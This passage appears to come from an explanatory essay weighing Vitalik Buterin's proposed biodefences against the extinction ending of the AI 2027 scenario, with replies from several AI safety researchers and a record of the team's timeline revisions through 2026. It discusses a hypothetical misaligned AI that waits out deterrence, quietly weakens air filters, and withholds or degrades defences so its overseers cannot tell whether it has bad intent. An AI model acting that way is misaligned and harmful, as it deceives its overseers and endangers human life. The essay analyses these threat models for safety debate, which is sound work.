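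Buterin estimates that better air quality could cut transmission to a quarter, quick quarantine could cut it to a third, and even a crude boost to immunity could cut it by a further third. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles from spreading. That is just about true at the top of his range, but with a 10-fold reduction, a measles case that would have infected 15 people would still infect 1.5, and the epidemic would grow.

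Coverage is a bigger problem, because if only half of infections happened in places with clean air, the fourfold reduction would shrink to 1.6-fold and the total reduction to about sevenfold. Each case of a disease as contagious as measles would then infect about two people. The quarantine figure also depends on the tests working on a disease that a superintelligence has designed to escape notice. Detection could still spoil this attack even if it didn't stop the outbreak, because an alarm a month before the spray would give people time to hide, look for treatments and find out who had released the diseases.

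Buterin acknowledges that these measures don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, but he doubts that either could produce such a sudden and complete victory. He expects a biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous even with good defences. He hopes that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose.

Deterrence might only delay an attack, however. Consensus-1 is patient and could respond to better defences by waiting until it had more drones or had quietly weakened the filters.

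### Who would build the defences

Buterin says that his defences work only if Consensus-1 doesn't control all the world's police and soldiers, can't hack every country's systems at once, and hasn't persuaded people that they have nothing to fear. He is optimistic about defending against hacking because developers could use AI to find bugs in their software before releasing it. He wants people to have their own loyal AIs to protect them against persuasion.

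Most of the replies say that powerful AIs loyal to people would not exist. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, notes that in the race ending nobody learns how to make a powerful AI loyal to anyone. He imagines OpenBrain and its Chinese rival buying, merging with or crushing the other companies in 2028. The second-strongest AI would then also be misaligned and on the same side as the strongest. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, adds in the discussion that AIs could choose not to invent any defence that threatened their plans, or could make a bad version of it.

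Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks that leaving out good defences might expose the AI. OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had left out an obviously good idea, the staff would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could spend heavily on other defences and that people would never agree on whether the gaps showed bad intent. But he accepted that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain already distrusted the AI and wanted the defences built.

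Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about what would happen if a loyal AI did exist but was six months behind. Kokotajlo fears it would lose, while Davidson thinks six months would matter little when physical infrastructure takes years to build. The answer depends on how fast industry is growing. A side that is six months behind has about 70% as many robots as its opponent if robots double every year, but less than 2% if they double every month. Davidson has the better argument at the slower growth that the robot figures support, at least until the stronger AI finds a way round the defences.

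A country with good filters and secure computers would still face an army. Kokotajlo gives the example of France, which would have to defeat robots and drones built by American and Chinese industry combined to stop Consensus-1 from winning. But he agrees that good defences could prevent a single decisive strike, and says the real event would probably be messier than the story, perhaps more like a war. He and his colleagues kept the story simple partly to save space.

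A messy war could take much longer than a few hours of poisoning, and it would give people a reason to scatter. It would also destroy factories and power lines that the AI needed. If Buterin is right, extinction in mid-2030 is therefore considerably less likely if any strong AI is on people's side. His argument is much weaker for the scenario as written, where people have handed over nearly all their means of defence before they know they need them.

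### How the dates have changed

Despite the title, the team's middle estimates for human-level AI were later than 2027 when they published the scenario. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they started writing, but it had slipped to 2028 by then. They still considered 2027 the single most likely year. Their forecasts have since moved in both directions:

- *By January 2026* they had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was around 2030 and Lifland's around 2035. Newspapers reported the delay, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained of substantial errors in their articles.
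- *In February* Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%.
- *In April* Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI agents had improved faster than expected.
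- *In August* their dates became slightly earlier again, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.
- *In November* Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down.

The November change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping. The AI 2027 team calculated that this put the acceleration five months ahead of their scenario. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but many people remain sceptical.

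These revisions are about software, and nobody on the team has published a new estimate for the two and a half years between superintelligence and extinction. Lifland did forecast a longer preceding stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence. That stage takes less than a year in the scenario. In the AXRP interview, which predates the November revision, his median for it was two years, and he gave it about a one-in-five chance of taking more than ten.

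The team's latest revision brings superintelligence closer, but it also gives the AI more to build before it can do without people. If superintelligence arrives in December 2027, the robot industry will be making roughly 200,000 humanoids a year. If it arrived in 2035 instead, the industry would have had up to eight more years to grow through ordinary commerce.
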